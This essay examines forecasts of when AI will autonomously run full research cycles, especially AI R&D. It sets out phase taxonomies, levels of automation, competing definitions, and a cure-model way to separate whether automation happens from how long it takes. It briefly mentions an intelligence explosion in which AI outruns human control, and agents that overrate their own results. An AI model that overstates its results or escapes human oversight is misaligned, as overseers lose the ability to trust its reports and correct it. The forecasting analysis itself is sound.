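# How long until AI can run entire research cycles on its own

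## What a research cycle is and what it means to automate it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of scientists and engineers: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, and interpreting and reporting the results. AI already does many of these steps, and a few systems have gone from an idea to a finished paper without help. Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will do all of the steps together, reliably and without human direction. The disagreement matters most for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are trying to automate that work. If they succeed, each generation of AI could help build the next.

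A research cycle is one full pass from choosing a question, through design, experiment and analysis, to a reported result that shapes the next question. Full automation means that AI runs these cycles reliably and without human direction. The systems that might do this are agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a computing cluster or a laboratory robot. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again until it has something to report.

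### The six phases of a cycle

Economists studying which jobs a technology will affect often start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its entries are too coarse for AI research. One task listed for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Earlier schemes had fewer phases. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked researchers which of their tasks AI might take over, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, roughly follow Owen's account with four stages that run from ideas to analysis. Epoch AI's separate phase for deciding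 is useful because people still do most of the deciding.

A project from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows the phases in practice. It tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 75 would close three quarters of the gap.

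Deciding covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put people and computers. Anthropic's staff did this part, choosing the problem and creating the scoring rubric. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division at that company, where people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because a one-line decision may lead to ten thousand lines of code. People supply the research judgement, meaning skill at choosing problems, picking the next experiment and deciding which results to trust.

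The design phase turns a question into hypotheses, experiments and engineering plans. In the supervision project, the agents designed every experiment themselves, but they had a clear number to raise. Agents do worse when progress depends on a fresh idea. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt reports setting agents to improve an AI system that experts had already optimised well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, and spent most of their time on small tweaks. Greenblatt thought they were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which ones to pursue. This was in early 2026, with models that are no longer the newest.

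Building, which means writing code and preparing datasets, has changed the most. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People direct and review this work, and an automated reviewer now also reads each proposed change.

The next phase is running the experiments, which Epoch AI splits into watching training and test runs for trouble, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping models in public use stable. The supervision project used 800 cumulative hours of agent work and about $18,000 of computing. Agents have become good at troubleshooting larger runs. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the problem to an obscure debugging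 setting, which would have taken a person two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one team has stopped holding them. People still decide whether to scale up a run, pause it or deploy the resulting model.

When analyzing experiments, agents can plot results and find patterns across runs, but they have more trouble judging how far to trust a result. Greenblatt found that agents on small safety projects often judged something good when it was not. In the supervision project, agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic puts into production, so the original question remained partly open.

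Communication, the last phase, covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. Anthropic's agents shared findings with other agents working in parallel. Epoch AI notes that some tasks on its list, such as writing a memo of key takeaways, may disappear if AIs have other ways to inform each other. People still receive the final report and choose the next question.

Research cycles can also contain smaller ones, as they did in this project. The agents repeatedly formed a hypothesis, tested it and formed a new one, all within one large cycle whose question came from people. Whether an AI has "run a research cycle" therefore depends on which cycle one counts. The definition of full automation includes choosing the question, so it refers to the large cycle.

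### Three levels of automation

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Asked how the automation of AI research would go, 17 of them described much the same path, which the study divides into three levels. At the first level, AI speeds up people's work, and human oversight limits the pace. At the second, AI handles sub-tasks on its own while people keep the high-level direction. At the third, it carries out complete research cycles.

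The boundary between the lower two levels is unclear. One interviewee pictured the speed-up level as an assistant that made coding five times as fast, and the sub-task level as one that made it three to five times as fast. Epoch AI's rating scale, which applies to single tasks, is a better guide because it separates doing the work from being in charge of it. A task scores 2 if AI assists while a person mostly drives, 3 if AI does large chunks under close direction, 4 if AI completes most of it from a high-level request and a person approves the output, and 5 if AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

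AI at the leading companies now mostly carries out research sub-tasks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

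Automating individual sub-tasks does not lead smoothly to automating complete cycles. As AI takes over some tasks, the ones it does worst fill more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole cycle however fast the other steps become. Chan and colleagues expect that human work could also shift towards checking that experiments have the right design and ran correctly. A company where people spend all day on these checks has automated a great deal without reaching the top level.

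### Four events that forecasts confuse

"AI automates research" can refer to at least four different events, and they may lie many years apart.

Automating a research cycle can mean that an AI completes a single cycle once. The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers from its own ideas. One success shows that automation is possible, but gives little information about its cost or how many attempts failed first.

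Completing cycles reliably is a much stronger condition. Suppose an agent gets each of the six phases right 90% of the time, and errors in different phases are independent. It then completes about 53% of its cycles, and completes five in a row only about 4% of the time. This estimate is too low for an agent that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them, and too high for one that doesn't know it has failed. Models that often succeed at real work are still not dependable at it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

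A third possibility is that AI does all the research in one field. Running cycles reliably is not enough for this, since AI might handle every routine cycle while people supply the few that change the field's direction. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring automation by what would happen if the people left. If every human left farming tomorrow, output would fall by 100%, even with excellent tractors. A field reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when AIs could make some progress alone, however slowly and wastefully. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would hurt progress more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Cotra sets the threshold for "full automation" of AI R&D a little beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by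 less than 25%. Greenblatt uses a stricter figure of about 5%. Cotra thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left alone, but does not rule out that they have already reached adequacy.

The last stage is AI doing all research in every field. This includes work with cells, materials, telescopes and patients, so it depends on robots and laboratories as well as reasoning.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own, more capable successors. Even a thousand reliable research cycles on protein folding would not change the AI that ran them. Full automation of AI R&D comes closest, because it would supply the labour that self-improvement needs, but how much that labour would achieve is uncertain. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether progress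 would then accelerate or level off. Some fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly outrun humanity's ability to control them (Fortune, 2026). Such an explosion depends on the size and speed of the feedback, so a person can expect automated AI R&D without expecting an explosion. Automation of all research would include AI R&D, but self-improvement could begin long before AI had mastered, say, field ecology.

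"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, concerns breadth. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most such work is not research, so an AI could complete research cycles, even dependably, and still fall well short of AGI. It could also automate all of AI R&D before reaching AGI, since so much of that work happens on computers. Automating every science would require more than AGI at the top end of human skill but less elsewhere, because an AI would not need to do jobs outside research, such as running a restaurant. People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In January 2026 Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, rejected a claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term for a far more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good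 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How people who agree give different dates

Forecasters usually give a median date. A median of 2031 means they see a 50% chance that the event happens by then and a 50% chance that it happens later, perhaps much later. Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened. Good criteria refer to something observable. Cotra's 25% test is a clear idea but would make a poor criterion, because no company will dismiss its researchers to run it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, are easier to use. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. Models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is only part of a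 research cycle, so a forecast that resolves on such a test may come true years before AI can run a whole cycle.

Two people who accept all of Greenblatt's forecasts from spring 2026 can still give dates more than three years apart for when AI will take over research, if they have different events in mind. Greenblatt's median for parity in AI R&D is early 2031. For the whole industrial base behind AI, including energy, materials, robotics and manufacturing, plus the capacity to win wars, the date is late 2034. Cotra's median for parity in AI research is early 2030, only about a year from Greenblatt's, so here the choice of event changes the date more than the choice of forecaster. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

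Comparing probabilities takes the same care. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation by that date, on the 5% test, at about 26%. Some of that gap must be real disagreement, but some may come from the different definitions. A system that could plausibly build a successor might still do so much more slowly than a system working with human colleagues, which would satisfy Clark's wording but fail Greenblatt's test.

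Forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Greenblatt accounts for ordinary regulation but mostly leaves out aggressive intervention.

Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong gap between milestones, even when both dates come from the same forecaster. If two milestones must be reached in sequence, and each takes one, two or nine years with equal chance, the median wait for each is two years. But the median time to complete both is ten years, because a long delay at either step is enough to push the total up. Subtracting the medians gives a gap of eight years, when the median gap is two. The same effect appears in Greenblatt's forecasts. The median dates for AI R&D parity and for AI that beats top experts across the board are about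 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years between the two.

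## Whether it can happen and how long it will take are separate questions

Two people who agree on which event they are forecasting can still misunderstand each other if one is asking whether it will ever happen and the other is asking how soon. People use the word "possible" for both questions. A professor from China whom Field and colleagues interviewed described how users of the social network Weibo react to the idea of an intelligence explosion: "people don't think it's possible... they think it's years ahead." These are different opinions, because someone who thinks an event is years ahead expects it to happen and should be able to say roughly how many years it will take.

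### Four meanings of "possible"

In the weakest sense, something is possible in principle if no law of nature or logic rules it out. Human brains are physical systems and they do research, so it is hard to see what law would stop a machine from doing it too. Whether something is possible in this sense has a yes-or-no answer that doesn't change with time. Travel to other stars breaks no law of physics either, so the fact that something is possible in principle is very little evidence of when it will happen.

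People more often disagree about whether automation is possible with known methods, which means more computing power, more data and better engineering but no fundamentally new idea. Clark thinks all the pieces are in place for automating the engineering side of producing today's AI systems. He thinks models may also come to have original research ideas if they keep improving as developers train them with more computing power and data. Someone who thinks known methods will fall short can still believe that automation will come after somebody finds the missing idea. That wait is much harder to estimate than the time it takes to build something from a known design, but it is still a question of how long, unless the idea might never be found.

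Cost works similarly. Few organisations will run research cycles that cost more than the results are worth. Suppose an automated cycle costs 64 times as much as the same cycle with human researchers, and the cost halves every year. The two costs are equal after six years, so the expense only delays automation. But if the cost has a floor, perhaps because experiments need scarce computing power or months in a laboratory, it may never fall far enough. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. How much organisations will spend also depends on the field. A former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries, which would make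 AI research one of the first fields where automation is worth the cost.

The last sense, possible by a given date, already involves how long something will take. CSET cites OpenAI's goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Almost everyone would agree that this is possible by then, because "possible" doesn't specify a probability. The same vagueness helps people with very different expectations to agree. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and critics who expect slower change both call it "possible" that AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. People could agree with that statement whether they put the chance at 15% or 90%.

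### What 25 researchers agreed on

Field and colleagues' interviews are the most direct evidence on which of these questions divides AI researchers. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven had written papers on automating AI research or recursive self-improvement that the team found on Google Scholar, eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models and AI agents for science, and ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. The team also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

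Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how participants expected AI to speed up AI R&D, what companies would do with such AI, and what risks and rules might follow. Field read the transcripts and grouped the recurring themes. The team sorted participants into categories, such as those who saw a clear path and those who saw major obstacles, by giving Claude one transcript at a time and asking it to identify the person's position.

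Almost all participants accepted that AI could come to do AI research and improve itself. One passage of the paper reports that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement, while another reports that two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Both counts concern self-improvement, which is a stronger claim than research automation, so the two who dismissed it may still have thought that AI could run ordinary research cycles.

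This near-agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the paper does not report how likely participants thought self-improvement was. Someone who gives it a 5% chance and someone who gives it 95% both agree that it is possible. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) concludes that the researchers "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible" and differ over timing, speed and mechanism. That somewhat overstates the agreement in the interviews, because besides the two who dismissed the premise, 16 of the 25 expressed some doubt that improvements would build on each other.

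Participants disagreed most clearly about what further progress would require. Of the 21 who addressed this, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the work of human researchers. Most current employees of frontier companies were in this group. Academics were more divided, and several thought that progress would need a conceptual breakthrough, for example in memory or creativity. But affiliation was only a rough guide to people's views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, describing it as an enormous search through the choices that go into building a model. A PhD student disagreed, at least about the most important ideas. The student argued that even experts can't reliably recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, and that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while valuable ideas are rare exceptions.

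Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is validation, because an AI can easily produce a thousand ideas but someone has to discard the bad ones. Field describes the underlying disagreement as whether paradigm-shifting ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. More of the same progress should eventually be enough if the difference is one of degree, and the question is how much more. A difference in kind would require a discovery, and there is no trend from which to extrapolate when that will happen.

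One researcher at a frontier company used such a trend, assuming that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling about every four months. The researcher estimated that AI would need perhaps five more doublings, or about 20 months, to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. Someone waiting for a breakthrough can't make a similar calculation, so the two camps' estimates should differ in uncertainty as well as in date.

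Participants had several explanations for the divide between companies and universities. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see progress first-hand, and one former employee recalled watching a series of objections turn out to be false. Companies also have financial reasons to exaggerate. In universities, a researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crackpot. Only first-hand experience is a reason to give company researchers' forecasts more weight, and it is a limited one, because watching old objections fail is less informative about obstacles that the companies have not reached yet.

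The sample cannot show how common any of these views is. About one in seven of those invited took part, and search terms such as "intelligence explosion" find people who already take the subject seriously, whether or not they believe in it. Some of the contacts came through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. One of the main questions was how participants expected AI to accelerate AI R&D, which assumes that it will. Field grouped the themes alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have grouped them the same way. The interviews are also more than a year old. Field reported that by August 2026 AI had already passed some of the milestones participants had named as signs of approaching self-improvement.

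### Separating the chance from the wait

A short formula keeps the two questions apart. Let p be the chance that full automation ever happens, and let G(t) be the chance that it happens within t years if it happens at all. The overall chance that it happens within t years is then

F(t) = p · G(t)

Medical statisticians use the same formula, called a "cure model", for diseases where treatment cures some patients and the rest eventually relapse. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) writes the chance that a patient has not relapsed by time t as S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t), where 1 − p is the share of cured patients and S_u(t) is the same chance for an uncured patient. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives F(t) = p · G(t), with G(t) = 1 − S_u(t). Here, full automation corresponds to relapse, and a "cured" world is one where full automation never happens.

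A hypothetical forecaster, A, is certain that full automation will happen and gives a median wait of ten years. Another, B, thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will ever happen, but gives a median wait of four years if it does. Both assume exponential waiting, which means that if automation is going to happen, the hazard rate (the chance that it happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet) is constant. With a median wait of m years, the probability that automation happens within t years, if it ever does, is G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

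| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it ever happens (p) | 100% | 50% |
| Median wait if it happens | 10 years | 4 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 29% | 29% |
| Chance within 20 years | 75% | 48% |
| Chance in the next 5 years, after 5 years without success | 29% | 17% |

For the first five years, A's probability is 1 − 2^(−5/10), or 29%. B's is half of 1 − 2^(−5/4), or half of 58%, which is also 29%. Over 20 years the forecasts diverge, because B's probability can never exceed 50%.

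They also respond differently to failure. Suppose five years pass and AI still cannot run research cycles reliably on its own. A was certain from the start that it eventually would, so A treats the failure as a delay and gives the next five years the same 29%. B also has to consider that it may never happen. At the start, B put 50% on "never" and 21% on "later than five years from now". With the other 29% ruled out, the chance that it will ever happen is 21 out of 71, or about 30%. Multiplying this by the 58% chance that it happens within five years, if it ever does, gives B a 17% chance for the next five years.

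A single date can therefore hide what two people disagree about. A and B seem to agree when asked for the chance of automation within five years, but B seems more optimistic when asked how long it will take if it happens. A's overall chance reaches 50% in ten years, while B's never does. Evidence that AI is improving quickly would do little to bring them together, because B already expects a short wait if automation happens. To resolve their disagreement, they would need to discuss what might stop automation altogether.

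A constant hazard rate keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is not always realistic. A forecaster who relies on a steady trend in AI abilities would expect the rate to rise as systems get closer to what research requires. After five years without success, that forecaster might expect a shorter remaining wait than before if the trend had continued, or a much longer one if it had stopped.

Even good data can separate p from G only up to a point. If a medical study ends too early, a cured patient looks exactly like one who relapses after it ends. *Single-index mixture cure model under monotonicity constraints* (2022) describes this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that different parameter values fit the same observations. Research automation is a harder case, because there is only one history to observe instead of hundreds of patients. A third forecaster, C, might be certain that automation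 will come, but give a 50% chance that known methods suffice, with a median wait of four years, and a 50% chance that it takes a breakthrough, with a median wait of 400 years. C's chance of success within 20 years would then be 50%, against B's 48%, so "never" and "probably not for centuries" are almost the same forecast for anyone planning for the next two decades.

Some real forecasts resemble C's. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI destroying humanity this century and 11 who were sceptical of that risk, mostly forecasters with strong track records. The worried group gave a median chance of 88% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in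 the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. These forecasts are old, and neither event is research automation. Still, they show that people who seem to disagree about whether powerful AI is coming may instead disagree about what it will do after it arrives.

### Where the restatement runs into trouble

"How long until AI can do research on its own?" assumes that it will. Someone who thinks p is low has no way to say so, and may name a distant date that they don't really believe in. Some participants in CSET's workshop pictured futures in which full automation never arrives. In one, AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes, so people remain the bottleneck. The formula can easily represent this view if forecasters are asked for p. Leaving p out does little harm to a forecast for the next 20 years, as C's example shows. It does more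 harm when the subject is whether human scientists will have a permanent place in research, because that depends on whether full automation arrives in 2450 or never.

The philosopher Karl Popper's argument, if it succeeds, is more damaging, since it would leave no basis for giving dates at all. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mostly on the second step. If knowledge really grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He set out the full proof in another book and credited the technique to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Applied here, the argument would be that full automation may depend on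 an idea nobody has had, and that nobody could predict that idea without already having it.

But predicting what an idea will be is different from predicting when someone will find it. A thief who tries the combinations of a four-digit lock at ten a minute doesn't know which one will work, but does know the lock will open within 1,000 minutes, with an even chance of opening within 500. Research is much less orderly, because nobody has a list of the ideas left to try or knows that the right one would be on it. So Popper's argument is a good reason to spread a forecast over many years and to keep p below 1, but it doesn't rule out giving dates. It also counts against confident sceptics, because if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can be sure the missing idea won't arrive next year. The argument is weakest where known methods are enough, as Clark believes they are for the engineering.

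Max Daniel, a researcher, has argued that forecasting advanced AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay that draws on Popper to argue against attempts to plan for the distant future, replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. A child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. This is a fair criticism of anyone who simply extends a trend, but it is less of a problem for a forecaster who gives one set of dates in case the trend continues, another in case it stops, and a probability for each.

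Popper wrote that his argument allowed for forecasts of this kind, which predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. For research automation, some of the most important conditions are political. By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, put the chance of a binding legal restriction by 2031 at 20%.

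A forecast that doesn't mention possible government restrictions mixes a view about technology with a view about politics. Suppose two people agree that full automation has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 without a restriction and a 10% chance with one. If the first thinks a restriction is 20% likely, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If the second thinks it is 70% likely, the overall forecast is 22%. The forecasts differ only because the two people disagree about what governments will do. Forecasts can also affect the decisions they depend on. If officials restrict automation because they believe a forecast that it is two years away, the restriction will make that forecast wrong. Giving a separate date for each policy avoids both problems.

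Waiting won't settle a dispute about what counts as research. When OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" in September 2026, FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met a milestone requiring a system described as "autonomous". The announcement had already happened, so the remaining doubt was largely about what the word meant. The same problem arises in the "expanding pie" picture in CSET's workshop report, in which people keep finding new kinds of contribution as AI takes over the old ones. If this is right, AI might one day do everything that researchers did in 2026 while human researchers are still busy. Observers could then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI had automated research.

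Separate forecasts can resolve much of this disagreement. "AI can do every task that researchers did in 2026" and "people can no longer add anything useful to research" are different events, and p may be far lower for the second. Some disagreement may remain, because someone who believes that a result is only science once a human understands it is making a claim about the purpose of research, which a forecast can't settle.

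### How to restate a dispute

Turning "will AI ever do research on its own?" into a question two people can usefully argue about takes four steps. The joint essay in Asterisk is a good test case because the two sides had tried hard to find out where they differed. Three of the writers had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about a year. The other two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

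An estimate of how long it will take should first define the event. The two sides chose "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a property of an AI system together with its surroundings, which no company could produce in the laboratory alone. A better event would be one that both sides could recognise if it happened. For example, Google DeepMind publishes whether its models have reached the company's own thresholds for automating machine-learning R&D, and FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that the company will report reaching one by the end of 2027. This is easy to check, though it depends on the company's judgement and on what it chooses to report. The exact wording also matters, because small changes to survey questions can change the dates people give.

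The next step is to ask each person for p, which the Asterisk essay doesn't give for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but that people will still have plenty to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. If deciding how to use AI includes deciding what it should investigate, they might give a high p for most research tasks but a low one for full automation, where AI also chooses the question.

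The next step is to ask forecasters for the dates when the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that the event happens at some point. That assumption needs stating, because forecaster B's 50% date is four years away with it, and without it B's chance never reaches 50%. A's three dates are about 1.5, 10 and 33 years away, and B's are seven months, 4 years and 13 years away. The 10% date matters most to someone who has to prepare for automation, and the 90% date shows how seriously a forecaster takes the possibility of a long delay. The three *AI 2027* authors gave only medians for strong AGI, of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than that author's median when they published the scenario in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Without 10% and 90% dates, it is hard to know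 whether the two sides' forecasts overlap.

Finally, it helps to know what evidence would change these numbers. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up at least threefold for a two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. Strong scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have been less informative, because many participants already expected AI to reach that level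 by 2027. With 18 participants the numbers are only suggestive, but the method can help identify which future results would be most informative.

People who disagree about the long-term future of AI cannot always find a near-term question that would narrow their disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, two groups with different estimates of AI risk spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring those estimates closer together. One of the best they found would close the gap by only about 5% on average. Some of the Asterisk essay's writers had a similar experience at CSET's workshop in July 2025, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides expected AI to do very well on benchmarks, and neither expected strong AGI before 2029. Events could therefore match both sides'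 predictions for several years without showing which side was right about the longer term.

CSET's report adds that each camp can explain away evidence against it. In 2025, someone who expected slow progress could point out that AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only needed better software tools. It helps if people write down in advance how evidence would change their estimates. Forecaster B, for instance, would commit now to lowering the five-year chance from 29% to 17% if the next five years pass without success, and A would have to admit that five years of failure would not change A's estimate.

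## The case for full automation within a few years

Most people who expect full automation within a few years are thinking of AI R&D. They argue that this work happens on computers, where agents can check their results quickly, and that most progress comes from small steps like those agents already take. They add that agents are getting better at the judgements people still make, and that companies have the data, money and motive to automate the rest. If they are right, a few more years of the current trend will be enough to automate AI R&D fully.

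Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, "and possibly all of it". The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The table compares their forecast with four others, each about a slightly different event.

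| Source | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal, with no probability |
| Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor without human help | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | AI systems design and build their own successors | No date or probability |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI R&D projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
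| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead) | The leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to code | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

### OpenAI's two goals

In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described the intern as a system that would significantly speed up human research, and the researcher as fully autonomous and able to run independent projects. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less specific. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he wanted "a true automated AI researcher" and to "define what that means".

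On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Its definition of an intern requires only well-defined tasks done under human direction, though some of them would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so outsiders can check little of the claim. In July Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. That makes the announcement more believable, though Brown is not an independent source. Reaching the first goal is still only weak evidence about how long the second will take, because a researcher also has to choose the questions.

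The second goal may also be less demanding than it first sounded. In September 2026 OpenAI described an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explained this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input. OpenAI could therefore meet its goal on time with people still supervising the research, which would not be full automation.

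A company's target is not a forecast either, since it can make sense to aim for a date with only a one-in-four chance of success. When Altman announced the goals, he said OpenAI might "totally fail". Pachocki (2026) comes closer to a forecast in *An Alien Mind*, where he cites internal results and reports "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". But he gives no date and doesn't say that progress will continue at this speed, only that it could.

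### Clark's forecast and Anthropic's three futures

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his forecast in May 2026. He expects someone to demonstrate the whole process on a smaller model first, because frontier models cost far more and need many people's work. His two probabilities imply that if 2027 passes without success, the chance for 2028 is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If 2028 also passes without success, he would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and people will have to invent something new. His view resembles forecaster C's, who expected automation soon if known methods suffice and much later if they don't.

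Forecasters rarely say in advance what it would mean if they were wrong, and it is useful that Clark does. But Clark's conclusion would follow only if companies had kept going as fast as they could. If they had slowed down for safety reasons, we would learn little about the technology from a missed date.

In the essay by Clark and Marina Favaro, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve.

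Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a future in which AI does most of the work of AI development while people continue to set research directions and judge results. It also describes a future of full recursive self-improvement, in which people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic calls this second future plausible but not inevitable, and its timeline of AI development dates it "20XX?".

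In the future Anthropic thinks likely, people still choose the questions, so research is not fully automated. That future could be a stage on the way there, but readers who cite the essay as a prediction of full automation within a few years claim more than Anthropic does.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *AI 2027*, the project's scenario from April 2025, AI automates most of a leading company's R&D by mid-2027, and a superhuman AI researcher follows later that year. The group was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

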